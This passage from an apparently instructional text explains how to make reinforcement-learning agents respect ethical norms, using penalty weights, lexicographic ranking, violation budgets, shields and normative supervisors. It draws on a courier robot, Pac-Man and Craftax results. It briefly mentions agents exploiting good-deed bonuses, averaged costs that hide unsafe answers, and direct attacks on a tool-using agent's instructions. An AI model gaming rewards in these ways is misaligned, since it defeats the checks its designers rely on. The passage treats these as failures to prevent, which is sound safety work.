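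Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that a suitable weight always exists under certain conditions. Any unethical policy has a lower ethical value than an ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it the worse choice. A finite task has finitely many policies that fix one action per state, so some weight is large enough to rule out every unethical one. The argument fails if there are infinitely many policies with ever smaller risks, because the weights required to rule them out may grow without limit.

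The theorem also assumes that an ethical policy exists. Suppose a child lies injured in the playground. Helping is praiseworthy but entering is a violation, so no policy is best at both helping and avoiding violations, and the theorem doesn't apply. The single reward would then add the reward for helping to the penalty for entering, and the values the designer chose for them would determine what the robot does. An ethical policy can also include violations. If the road were closed, the alley would count as ethical under this definition, since no remaining route has fewer violations. A stricter definition from 2022 allows no violations.

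### The public civility game

The standard test is a small grid in which two agents walk towards their goals and a piece of garbage blocks the left agent's path. That agent can throw the garbage at the other agent, get past without hitting anyone, or push the garbage to a bin. It earns 20 at its goal and loses 1 for each step before that. It also loses 10 in ethical reward if it hits the other agent and earns 10 if it puts the garbage in the bin. With a discount factor of 0.7, a bonus that arrives four steps later is worth 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4 at the start.

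| What the agent does | Task value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Gets past without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The steps are similar to those in the courier example. With a weight of 0.5, the agent avoids violence but leaves the garbage outside the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning at that weight took the garbage to the bin.

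*Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), a doctoral thesis that collects this work, includes an earlier version with two learning agents and hand-picked ethical rewards. Without these rewards, somebody got hurt in 63% of episodes and the garbage reached a bin in 13%. With them, nobody got hurt and the garbage always reached a bin, while the average trip lengthened from 3.68 to 4.08 time steps. This is a small delay, but the game was designed so that behaving ethically would take little extra time.

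A later version of the game has ethical rewards of 1 instead of 10, and its threshold for the weight is 7 instead of 0.7. The bonus for using the bin must exceed 7 in both versions, so a weight can be interpreted only if the size of the reward it multiplies is also known. The paper that derives the threshold of 7 describes its training run with a weight of 0.71, but that weight belongs to the earlier scale.

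Bonuses for good deeds also need more care than penalties. An agent that gets a reward of 10 for every piece of garbage it puts in a bin earns more when there is more garbage. The Craftax dilemmas use only penalties, so that agents have no ethical reward to exploit.

### When learning is only approximate

The theorem is about optimal policies, so it helps only if the agent finds one. Tabular Q-learning will find one given enough experience. Rodríguez Soto points out that no deep reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to do so, so an agent with a neural network may fail to learn the ethical policy even if the weight is correct.

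A weight just above the threshold makes this problem worse, so the smallest sufficient weight is a poor setting for a real learner. With w = 5.1, the road is worth 8 to the courier and the alley 7.98. The penalty makes the alley's return vary from trip to trip, with a standard deviation of 5.1 × 0.4 = 2.04. The courier would need about 42,000 trips down the alley before the difference of 0.02 was twice the standard error of its estimate. With w = 10, the difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 4, so 64 trips are enough.

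The margin is similarly thin in the thesis's example of a conversational agent that asks players survey questions during the video game Pong. The agent should ask respectfully, when players aren't absorbed in play. The calculated threshold was 0.49237, and the researchers set the weight to 0.5, less than 2% higher, although they had estimated the transition probabilities from only 500 runs of the game. The weight worked with simulated players. The agent asked most of its questions in the menus and got a larger share of valid answers than an agent without the ethical reward.

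Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) address tasks too large for an exact convex hull in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. They train a group of agents with neural networks to put the ethical reward strictly first. They then use a binary search to look for a weight at which agents trained on the single combined reward would behave like these reference agents. They test the method on a food-gathering game in which agents should help the whole population survive, and report that the agents learnt to do so.

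This extends the method to much larger environments but gives up the proof, because the reference policy is approximate and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a large enough weight exists. They also found that too large a weight can prevent agents from learning their own task, so a builder can't just choose a very large weight to be safe.

### Ranking instead of weighing

Lexicographic ordering needs no weight. The agent chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and considers task reward only to break ties. The courier would therefore take the road even if the reward for the playground were 1,000.

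*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) combines this with written norms. A program translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the agent's action is forbidden. If it is, the agent receives a fixed penalty in a separate ethical reward. The agent learns one set of action values for the ethical reward and another for the task. In each state it finds the actions with the highest ethical value, then picks the one among them with the highest task value.

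Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies every policy's total penalty by ten, so the policies stay in the same order. The lexicographic agent needs only that order, so any penalty works for it in principle. The result is weaker for an agent that adds the two rewards together. For example, with a penalty of 0.001 and a weight of 6, the courier would lose only 0.006 per violation and would go straight through the playground.

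The experiments used a version of Pac-Man in which the agent must be benevolent and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. On a grid of 15 squares with one ghost, an ordinary agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game. After 9,000 training games, the lexicographic agent and one using a weighted sum had identical results, eating 0.142 ghosts per game and winning 82% of their games, compared with 68.5% for the ordinary agent. Adding a filter that blocked forbidden actions cut violations to 0.001 per game, so most of the remaining violations were avoidable and the agents had not learnt the policy they should have learnt in theory.

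In a larger maze, where the agents had to estimate values from a few features, the weighted agent ate very few ghosts and still won 92% of its games. The lexicographic agent never left its starting square, because it could not violate a norm there and its task score only mattered in a tie.

The courier would have the same problem if it could also stay in the depot, with a return of 0 and no violations. With perfect estimates, the depot and the road tie on violations, and the courier takes the road because its return is 8. But if a small error makes the courier expect 0.001 violations on the road, it stays in the depot and stops delivering parcels. The usual remedy is to set a tolerance, for instance by treating all actions with fewer than 0.01 expected violations as equal. The builder then still has to choose a number, and with this tolerance the alley becomes acceptable if it is blocked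 on fewer than one day in 100.

Exceptions cause a different problem, because an agent can learn one only if its features include whatever the exception depends on. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the weighted agent in the large maze kept avoiding both, because its features didn't include a ghost's colour. Once its features included colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Similarly, a courier can learn the exception for medicine only if it can detect what is in the parcel.

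The method also can't express a contrary-to-duty obligation, since all forbidden actions receive the same penalty. A courier penalised once for entering the playground receives no further penalty for lingering there. A builder who uses plain penalties can add a smaller one for each second the courier stays inside.

### Learning the penalty from ordinary behaviour

All these methods need someone to specify what counts as a violation. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) instead identifies likely violations from records of how people behave while pursuing all sorts of goals. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, so something that people almost never do in a given situation is probably wrong. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, their method doesn't require recordings of people doing the agent's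 own task.

Their method, ethics shaping, uses the records to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each state, then compares these estimates with the agent's current policy.

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, the agent receives a penalty for it.
- If people usually take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent receives a bonus for it.
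- In all other cases the reward stays as it was.

The size of the penalty or bonus is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The designer chooses the constants and decides what "almost never" and "usually" mean.

In one test, a robot crosses a room of 100 squares to fetch milk. It should step around the eleven quiet babies in its way and comfort the five who are crying, but its own reward covers only the milk. There are 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot can behave well without giving up much reward. With ethics shaping, it crossed fewer quiet babies than without it. It also comforted more crying babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its route more thoroughly. In a driving task, a car with ethics shaping hit far fewer injured cats without a significant increase in collisions. Rescuing elderly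 people from traffic reduced the reward slightly more, since the car had to change lanes to reach them.

These experiments simulated people with random walks that followed ethical rules written by the researchers. Records of real people would contain many rare but harmless actions, which the method would also penalise. They would also contain bad habits. If people take the courier's alley on one trip in ten and the designer defines "almost never" as less than one in twenty, the method does not penalise taking it. Wu and Lin's approach is better suited to small courtesies that nobody would think to list than to a norm about driving among children.

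### Staying close to a virtuous policy

Regularisation penalises distance from a model policy instead of particular events. The affinity-based method described earlier uses a squared difference for this penalty, and no setting kept the courier out of the playground entirely.

The choice of distance changes this. Suppose the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model policy π₀. The best policy then takes each action a with a probability proportional to

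π₀(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

An action that the model never takes has π₀(a) = 0, so the agent never takes it either, whatever its return. Suppose the model takes the road on 90% of deliveries, the alley on 10% and the playground on none. With λ = 1 and no other penalty, the courier takes the alley on about 23% of deliveries, which leads to 4.6 violations per 100 deliveries. With λ = 0.25, it takes the alley on 86%. It never takes the playground at either value of λ.

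The zeros in the model policy therefore act as a bound, while the rest of the policy only provides an incentive. Developers of language models often use a divergence of this kind to keep a model near its starting point. But a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the divergence sets no such bound there.

### Whether one number is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can represent several moral values. The best argument that it can is the embedding theorem, which says that if a finite task has an ethical policy, there is a single reward whose optimal policies are all ethical-optimal. A single reward also has a practical advantage, because a designer who publishes an environment may not control the agents that learn in it. Rodríguez Soto notes that such agents may ignore a separate ethical reward or use algorithms that can't handle two rewards. If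 the environment gives agents only the sum of the two rewards, they can't ignore the ethical part.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* cites an argument against fixed weights by Vamplew and colleagues, who say that ethical, legal and safety constraints are competing objectives which a linear sum can't serve. One reason is that a weight can only select policies on the convex hull. Suppose the courier has a fourth route, a lane with a return of 8.4 and a 10% chance of a violation. The lane beats the road only if w is below 4 and beats the alley only if w is above 6, so no weight selects it, even for someone who would accept ten violations in 100 deliveries.

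Alternating between the road and the alley also gives ten violations in 100, with a better average return of 8.5, but a weight doesn't reliably produce this mixture either. At w = 5 the two routes tie and any mixture is optimal, while at any other weight the courier uses only one of them. A fixed weight also can't express a limit such as "at most one violation per episode", because the penalty for the fifth violation is the same as for the first.

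Weights for different values also interfere with each other. Suppose every trip by road wakes a resident, and the builder adds a penalty of v for noise. The road is now worth 8 − v, so the courier prefers it to the alley only if the playground weight exceeds 5 + 5v. A noise penalty of 2 raises the necessary weight from 5 to 15. If the builder had set the playground weight to 6 and added that penalty a month later, the courier would go back to using the alley, even though the playground norm had not changed.

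These objections apply to a fixed weighted sum, but a single number can be calculated in other ways. The Craftax agent with a violation budget for each episode learns from one number per step, but its training program keeps separate running totals for the task and the violations and combines them with a nonlinear rule. So the learner can receive one number as long as the designer doesn't reduce the values to a fixed sum too early. Keeping separate records also partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's complaint that a total doesn't show the reasons behind it.

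Vishwanath and colleagues think researchers should accept that multiple objectives and constraints can produce much ethical behaviour, and should now concentrate on how to represent ethics in them. This is sensible advice for anyone building an agent, because no way of combining objectives will correct a norm that permits the wrong thing.

### Choosing a method and checking the weight

A plain penalty suits matters of degree, such as noise, where the builder can say roughly how much return a violation is worth. Ethical embedding is better for a firm norm in a task small enough to solve exactly, especially if other people will train the agents. Lexicographic ordering requires control over the learning algorithm and accurate estimates, and it works best when the agent can avoid violations completely. Ethics shaping and regularisation suit conduct that is easier to demonstrate than to define.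 A builder can combine them with a penalty for the few norms that are written down.

Whichever method supplies the weight, the agent's behaviour usually reveals a bad one.

| What the builder sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Violations fall, then level off above zero | The weight is too small, or the rest are unavoidable | Train once without the task reward. If violations fall further, raise the weight |
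| The agent stands still or neglects its task | The weight is too large, or a strict ranking is reacting to small errors | Lower the weight or allow a tolerance |
| Repeated training runs end in different conduct | The weight is close to a threshold | Move it well above the threshold |
| The agent creates occasions for good deeds | The bonus is worth more than the deed | Limit the bonus or use only penalties |
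| Violations return after a change to the task reward | The old weight no longer fits the scale | Calculate it again |

The last of these is easy to overlook. If the delivery company doubles all the courier's returns to 20, 18 and 16, the threshold doubles to 10. The penalty of 6 that kept the robot on the road is now too small, so the robot takes the alley. All these checks rely on an accurate count of violations, so the builder should test the detector before adjusting the weight.

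## Capping violations on average or in every episode

With a penalty weight, the builder chooses how heavily to penalise each violation, and the number of violations follows from that choice. A cap instead lets the builder set the acceptable number of violations, and training adjusts the penalty weight to keep the agent within it.

The model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two items to the ordinary model: a cost c(s, a), which here is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and a violation budget d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost per episode, the problem is to

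maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

### A price that adjusts itself

The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which trains the agent to maximise

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned price of violation. After each batch of episodes, the training program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))

C is the average number of violations per episode in the batch, and η (eta) is a step size. The penalty per violation rises while C exceeds the budget and falls when C drops below it.

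Suppose the courier's cap is 0.1 violations per delivery, the step size is 1, and the batches are large enough for chance to average out. The weight on violations starts at 0, so the courier drives through the playground. After two batches the weight is 1.8, and the alley becomes the best route. The alley exceeds the cap by 0.1, so the weight rises by 0.1 per batch until it reaches 5, where the alley and the road tie. The best policy within the cap is an even mix of these two routes, which has a return of 8.5. Taking the playground on one delivery in ten and the road on the rest would also meet the cap, but its return is only 8.2.

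The method finds the right penalty but doesn't settle on that mix of routes. As with a fixed weight, the courier uses only one route whenever the penalty is above or below 5, so the penalty keeps crossing 5 and the courier keeps switching. Over many batches, the deliveries meet the cap on average. But if the builder stops training at the wrong moment, the courier will always take the alley and commit twice the permitted number of violations.

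Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this weakness is general. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. No fixed combination of rewards ensures that it learns to do so. They propose making the current penalty for violations part of the agent's state and updating it even after training. The courier would then keep switching between alley and road, and would need a working violation detector for as long as it made deliveries.

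In larger tasks, the penalty weight on violations can swing widely. If it adjusts too slowly, the agent keeps violating the limit. When it falls, the reward dominates until violations return, as *SGPC* (2026) describes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) damped the swings by making the weight also depend on how far violations currently exceed the limit and how fast they are rising.

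Damping doesn't always help. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the plain and damped updates as part of 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. Neither was consistently better. In one navigation task with a cap of 10, the plain update ended with an average cost of about 9 and the damped one with about 27. A builder therefore has to measure the finished agent's violations, whatever cap was set in training.

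### The same average, different days

A cap of 0.2 allows the courier to take the alley on every delivery. The penalty settles at 1.6 and the courier meets its cap exactly, but on about 20 deliveries in 100 it still takes the alley while children are there.

A cap on every episode is stricter than a cap on the average, but its effect depends on what counts as an episode. If each delivery is an episode, a limit of zero allows only the road, and a limit of one rules nothing out because no delivery contains more than one violation. It is more useful to treat a working day of ten deliveries as the episode, with a limit of one violation. The table is for an alley that is blocked or open independently on each trip.

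| Policy | Return per day | Violations per day | Days with more than one violation | Average violations on the worst tenth of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley or road at random, half each | 85 | 1 | 26% | 2.85 |
| Best policy that never exceeds one a day | 84.6 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Road only | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The second policy takes the alley until the first violation, then the road for the rest of the day. If it reaches the last delivery without a violation, it drives through the playground, because the budget still allows one violation and that route has the highest return.

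The random policy has slightly better averages than the second one, but it breaks the daily limit on about one day in four. The last column shows the difference by giving the worst-decile mean, which is the average over the worst 10% of episodes. The technical literature calls this conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Two formulas express the two kinds of cap. Let G be the pair of totals for an episode, its task return and its number of violations. Let u be a utility function that turns the pair into one number, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two criteria are

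u(E[G]), the utility of the expected return

E[u(G)], the expected utility of the return

The first criterion averages the episodes and then applies u, so good days can make up for bad ones, while the second applies u to each episode and then averages the results. If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, so changing a penalty weight cannot turn one into the other. They differ when u has a threshold. Suppose u is the day's return if there was at most one violation, and 0 otherwise. The random policy then scores 85 on the first criterion and about 62 on the second, while the policy that keeps within the limit scores 84.6 on both.

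### Training on each episode's own total

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* optimises the second criterion with a gated utility. For an episode with task return R, v violations and a budget of k, it is

u = R × σ(12 (k + 0.5 − v)) − ρv

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) acts as the gate. It is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once the agent exceeds it, at which point the agent loses nearly all of its return. The penalty ρ (rho) applies to every violation, including those within the budget. With k = 1 and ρ = 1, an episode with a return of 34 is worth 32.9 after one violation and −1.9 after two.

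A learner needs a reward at each step, not only at the end of the episode. The program therefore keeps running totals of return and violations, and rewards each step with the change in utility it causes. An agent with a return of 30 and one violation so far receives about −31 for its second violation, even if the game rewards the act. These changes add up exactly to the utility of the whole episode only without discounting. The experiments mostly used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which introduced an error of up to 3 or 4 units of return.

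The agent must also observe its running totals of violations. For example, a courier allowed to pass the school at most once a day needs a count of its trips past it. For a hard cap, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that the agent needs to remember only the remaining budget about its past violations.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the remaining budget to aim for a cap that holds with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the ordinary reward with a fixed penalty once the agent exceeds the budget. This changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm, so it works with any algorithm, and one policy can learn to handle several budgets. However, the guarantee requires an infinite penalty, so a real agent with a large finite penalty only approximates it.

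### The Craftax comparison

The Craftax researchers, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, compared four ways of training:

- a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, in versions that end the episode at the first violation, at the fourth, or never
- a weighted sum of task reward and violations, with five different weights
- the Lagrangian method, with average budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations
- the gated utility, both with a stated formula and with one learnt from labelled pairs of episodes.

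The experiments trained agents on three dilemmas. No Killing forbids killing harmless creatures, Sustainability forbids cutting more than eight units of wood, and Proportional Force forbids killing hostile creatures more than five tiles away. Including control experiments and three random seeds per setting, there were 183 training runs of a billion steps each. All the trained agents then played about 2,400 episodes per setting in the same environment, which counted violations without punishing them.

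The four methods had indistinguishable trade-offs between mean return and mean violations, but they differed in individual episodes. On No Killing, the unconstrained agent had a return of 37.1, and every method lost about 16% of that when bringing violations close to zero.

| Training method on No Killing | Mean return | Episodes with more than one violation | Worst-decile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
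| Gated utility, budget of 1 per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The Lagrangian agent came close to the gated one here, partly because its average budget was only half a violation. The weighted agent did much worse, but it also had a higher return and more violations on average, so part of the gap reflects a lenient weight. On Sustainability, the Lagrangian agent did far worse than the gated agent at similar returns of about 34.5. It exceeded one violation in 55% of episodes, against 10%, and the worst-decile means were 3.73 and 1.14. That result is less certain, because one of the runs collapsed and a strong fixed weight gave better averages than the other methods.

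There is good evidence that the gated agent's advantage comes from its training objective rather than from seeing its running totals. The researchers gave the same totals to agents trained on a weighted sum, and it made little difference. At a return of 32.5, the worst-decile mean was 1.12, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted agent with a return of 32.9. The gated agent had a lower worst-decile mean at a higher return.

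The experiment was limited to one environment and three seeds, and it did not test Sauté RL. The constraint in the Proportional Force dilemma did not bind, since even the unconstrained agent broke the norm only about once in 70,000 steps. That dilemma also showed a risk of learning the utility from examples. None of the example episodes contained more than one violation, and the learnt function sometimes ranked three violations above one.

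The gated agent also killed a creature in roughly half of its episodes on No Killing. This was within its budget, but anyone who thinks one killing is too many would have had to set the budget to zero.

### When the worst episodes resist control

In Craftax, limiting violations in every episode reduced return no more than limiting the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found that a per-episode limit sometimes reduces return more. They tested agents in simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. A cap of 25 on the average would allow one episode in four to incur 100 units if the other three incurred none.

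On three navigation tasks, five standard methods for constrained training had worst-decile mean costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One method met the budget on average in one task, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst-decile mean was 139 and it lost most of its return.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including one modelled on Sauté RL. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero, but the worst episodes stayed far over budget. On tasks where a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit, several methods kept the worst-decile mean within budget at a good return. Even the plain Lagrangian method could do this with a lower cap during training.

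Their explanation is that an agent can control its worst episodes only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. All of their agent's episodes on one running task were safe and had high returns, but only 7% were safe on one navigation task. The pattern holds for all eight tasks in their main comparison. However, the successes were all running tasks and the failures were all navigation tasks, so something else about navigation may explain the failures.

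This also suggests why the limit reduced the score so little in Craftax, where an agent can grow plants instead of killing cows, just as the courier can take the road. Before choosing a training method, a builder should look for a similar alternative, for example by inspecting the best-scoring trial episodes that contain no violation. If there are no such episodes, a stricter constraint may only produce an agent that does nothing useful and still commits violations in some episodes.

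### Answers that make up for one another

Average caps have another weakness when the cost can be negative, as it often is for language models. In one common design, a cost model scores each answer, and any score up to 0 counts as safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a cap of 0 even though its second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

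Their remedy is to count negative costs as zero, so that an extremely cautious answer cannot offset a harmful one. With the 2023 language model Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96.1% of answers safe under this method, compared with 90.6% under an earlier method that capped the average. When GPT-4 judged answers to other prompts, the figures were 72.0% and 51.2%. Both judges rated the new method safer, but their percentages differ too much for either to be taken as the true rate of safe answers.

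A builder can also cap the share of bad cases directly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, do this when fine-tuning a language model on new examples with supervised training, not reinforcement learning. They limit the share of safety examples on which the fine-tuned model may do worse than the original by more than a set amount. The target share was 5% in their main experiments. Such a limit is easier to explain than an average loss, but it doesn't restrict how bad the worst 5% become.

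For an agent that uses tools, small risks can accumulate over a long task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets one risk budget for the whole task and checks each proposed step against what remains, giving extra weight to the step's worst possible outcomes. The method is applied while the agent runs, without retraining. In one test with Llama3-70B, the success rate of direct attacks on the agent's instructions fell from 87.75% to 43.5%, which is a large improvement but far from a limit that holds in every episode.

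### When an average is the right target

Capping the average is appropriate when a good episode makes up for a bad one. The Craftax researchers give power and bandwidth budgets as examples. If a delivery company wants to limit its electricity bill, a day of heavy use followed by a day of light use does no lasting harm, and the Lagrangian method is the simpler choice. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) adds that averaging makes sense when the same user relies on the policy many times and the returns accumulate for that user. Averaging doesn't suit a patient who undergoes a treatment once, because that patient gets only one outcome.

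Some harms must be limited over several timescales at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small company that assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances. A large dose in one day is dangerous, but so are small doses that add up over a month or years. In the paper's numerical version, daily harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 and monthly harm around 400. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily danger point but adds up to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled worker would take in 28 units on the first day. A schedule based only on daily harm keeps the most skilled worker on the task despite the monthly harm, and one based only on monthly harm may give a colleague a dangerous dose in a single day.

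Courier noise is similar, because a yearly average would hide a single loud delivery at three in the morning, which is a different harm from a year of moderate disturbance. Residents on a quiet street also gain nothing from an average that includes a noisy street.

### Choosing and defending a budget above zero

A budget above zero accepts some violations in advance, so the builder should be able to justify it to the people those violations will affect. It helps to know how much extra return a slightly larger budget would bring. For the courier with an average cap, this is 5 units per additional violation up to a budget of 0.2, and 1.25 units beyond that. The same numbers are the thresholds for the penalty per violation. A builder can therefore ask the residents whether 5 more units of return are worth one more trip among the children. The residents have already said no for the playground,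 so the budget there is zero.

Sometimes a larger budget does not improve the return. In one of the navigation tasks that Spoor and colleagues studied, lowering the cap from 25 to 10 cut the return under the plain update by about 70%. In another it made almost no difference, so there was no reason to use the looser cap. A budget of four would also be hard to justify on No Killing, where raising the gated agent's budget from one violation to two and then four changed the return from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2, while the worst-decile mean rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10.

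The builder must also decide whether the budget is an allowance to use or a margin for accidents. The courier limited to one violation a day treats this limit as an allowance when it deliberately crosses the playground on its last delivery. A charge of 3 for each violation within the budget would stop this. The courier would take the alley until its first violation and then the road, and its return would fall only from 84.6 to about 84.5 a day. The Craftax researchers, by contrast, set the charge at 1 when a killing was worth about 2.5, because they wanted to see agents use the budget.

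Trained agents often exceed their cap, so it is sensible for builders to train with a lower cap than the one they intend to promise. The promise should specify the period, the unit, the worst-decile mean and the number of test episodes used to estimate it. With 100 episodes, the worst-decile mean is an average of only ten, and a promise with a stated confidence level needs a statistical test.

The unit matters most when there are many agents. If fifty couriers each have a budget of one violation a day, all fifty could cross the same playground in one afternoon without any exceeding its limit. To protect the children there, the company has to count violations per playground, with one count shared by all the couriers.

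## Blocking forbidden actions while the agent runs

A shield removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, whereas penalties and budgets change what the agent learns but leave every action available. The shield therefore works even if the agent has learnt nothing about the norm, and however large the reward for a forbidden action.

### A shield for the courier

For the courier, a shield works in four steps.

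1. It uses a model of what may follow each action. For the courier, the model is a map of the three routes, including the 0.2 chance that the alley is blocked.

2. It has a rule to check, here that the robot must never enter a state with the label "playground".

3. It applies the rule to the model's predictions and draws up the set of allowed actions.

4. The courier chooses from that set as it normally would, by taking the action with the highest value.

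The result depends on how far ahead the shield looks in step 3. A shield that checks only the next step removes the playground route but not the alley, because entering an alley breaks no rule. The courier then takes the alley, which returns 9, compared with 8 for the road. One time in five it reaches a dead end, where no allowed action delivers the parcel. The shield must then either strand the courier in the alley or let it through the playground.

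A shield that looks further ahead calculates the risk of each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × min risk(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each. The risk is 1 once the robot breaks the rule and 0 once it has delivered the parcel without breaking it. The alley's risk is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is above the risk limit of 0.05, so the shield blocks it. The table assumes that a robot at the dead end continues through the playground.

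| Shield | Allowed routes | Courier's choice | Violations in 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Playground, alley, road | Playground | 100 |
| Checks the next step | Alley, road | Alley | 20 |
| Looks ahead, risk limit 0.05 | Road | Road | 0 |

The last row also holds during training, since a courier that explores behind this shield can only try the road.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the builder's model puts the chance of a blockage at 4% when it is really 20%, the shield allows the alley and the 20 violations return. Even with a correct model, the limit applies to each decision separately. If the alley really were blocked on 4% of trips, the shield would correctly allow it, but the chance of at least one violation in 100 deliveries would be about 98%.

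Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, object that shields need a formal rule and a model of the environment, and that they can only allow or block. They propose a filter that changes the agent's action slightly instead. If the agent intends u₀, the filter picks the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + η V(u)

where V(u) measures how badly u breaks the norms and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the courier intends to pass a school at 10 km/h, the limit is 6, and V is the excess speed. With η = 4 the filter slows it to 8 km/h, and η must be at least 8 to bring it down to 6. If the courier intended 20 km/h, η would have to be at least 28. Like a penalty weight, η is a price, and a strong enough intention outweighs it.

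### A supervisor that reasons about norms

A normative supervisor is a shield that works from explicit norms. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added one to an agent that had already learnt to play Pac-Man. The maze has 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. In the "vegan" game, Pac-Man must not eat either ghost. At every move, the supervisor does the following:

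1. It turns the state of the game into labels, such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)", "a ghost is at (2, 4)" and "the ghost is scared".

2. It adds rules about what counts as what. If a scared ghost is on the square to the north or next to it, moving north counts as eating the ghost. This is deliberately cautious, because Pac-Man can't know where the ghost will go next.

3. A theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic derives which moves the norms forbid. Since eating a ghost is forbidden, so is any move that counts as eating one.

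4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the policy picks the best of the rest.

5. If no move complies, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It gives each move a score, the number of norms the move complies with minus the number it violates, and recommends the move with the highest score.

This design needs labels for the current state but no model of the environment. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) contrast it with the usual shield, which a program builds before the agent starts. The program works from a rule in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events using terms such as "never" and "until". The supervisor instead checks the norms at every step, so the builder can change them while the agent is running. Its logic can also express a contrary-to-duty obligation as a response to a violation,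 which they argue linear temporal logic can't do properly.

The Pac-Man tests went well, though not always at the first attempt. In a "vegetarian" game, where Pac-Man may eat one ghost but not the other, Neufeld and colleagues achieved full compliance only after adding norms, which they found with the help of the supervisor's log of events. The clearest evidence of the filter's effect comes from Neufeld's later experiment on a small board, described earlier, where the filter removed almost all the violations that trained agents still committed. The 2022 tests also covered permissions, a contrary-to-duty obligation, and norms that make the game harder to win. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with their own encoding of norms and a different reasoning program, and tested it over 1,000 games.

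The supervisor's main weakness is that it checks each move in isolation. In the courier example, like the shield that checks only the next step, it would allow the agent into the alley and then find no compliant action at the dead end. Alcaraz notes this problem in one of Neufeld's later studies, where an agent committed violations in deadlocks that it could have avoided.

Counting norms is a crude way to choose the least bad action. Suppose the courier at the dead end can either cross the playground, which breaks one norm, or reverse out of the alley, which breaks a norm against reversing and another against driving the wrong way down a one-way street. If no norm requires either action, crossing scores −1 on these norms and reversing scores −2, so the supervisor sends the robot across the playground, where it could hit a child. The ranked levels that Hatschka and colleagues use for norms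 would prevent this if the builder ranked the playground norm above the traffic norms.

### Restraining bolts, π-NoCCHIO and GRACE

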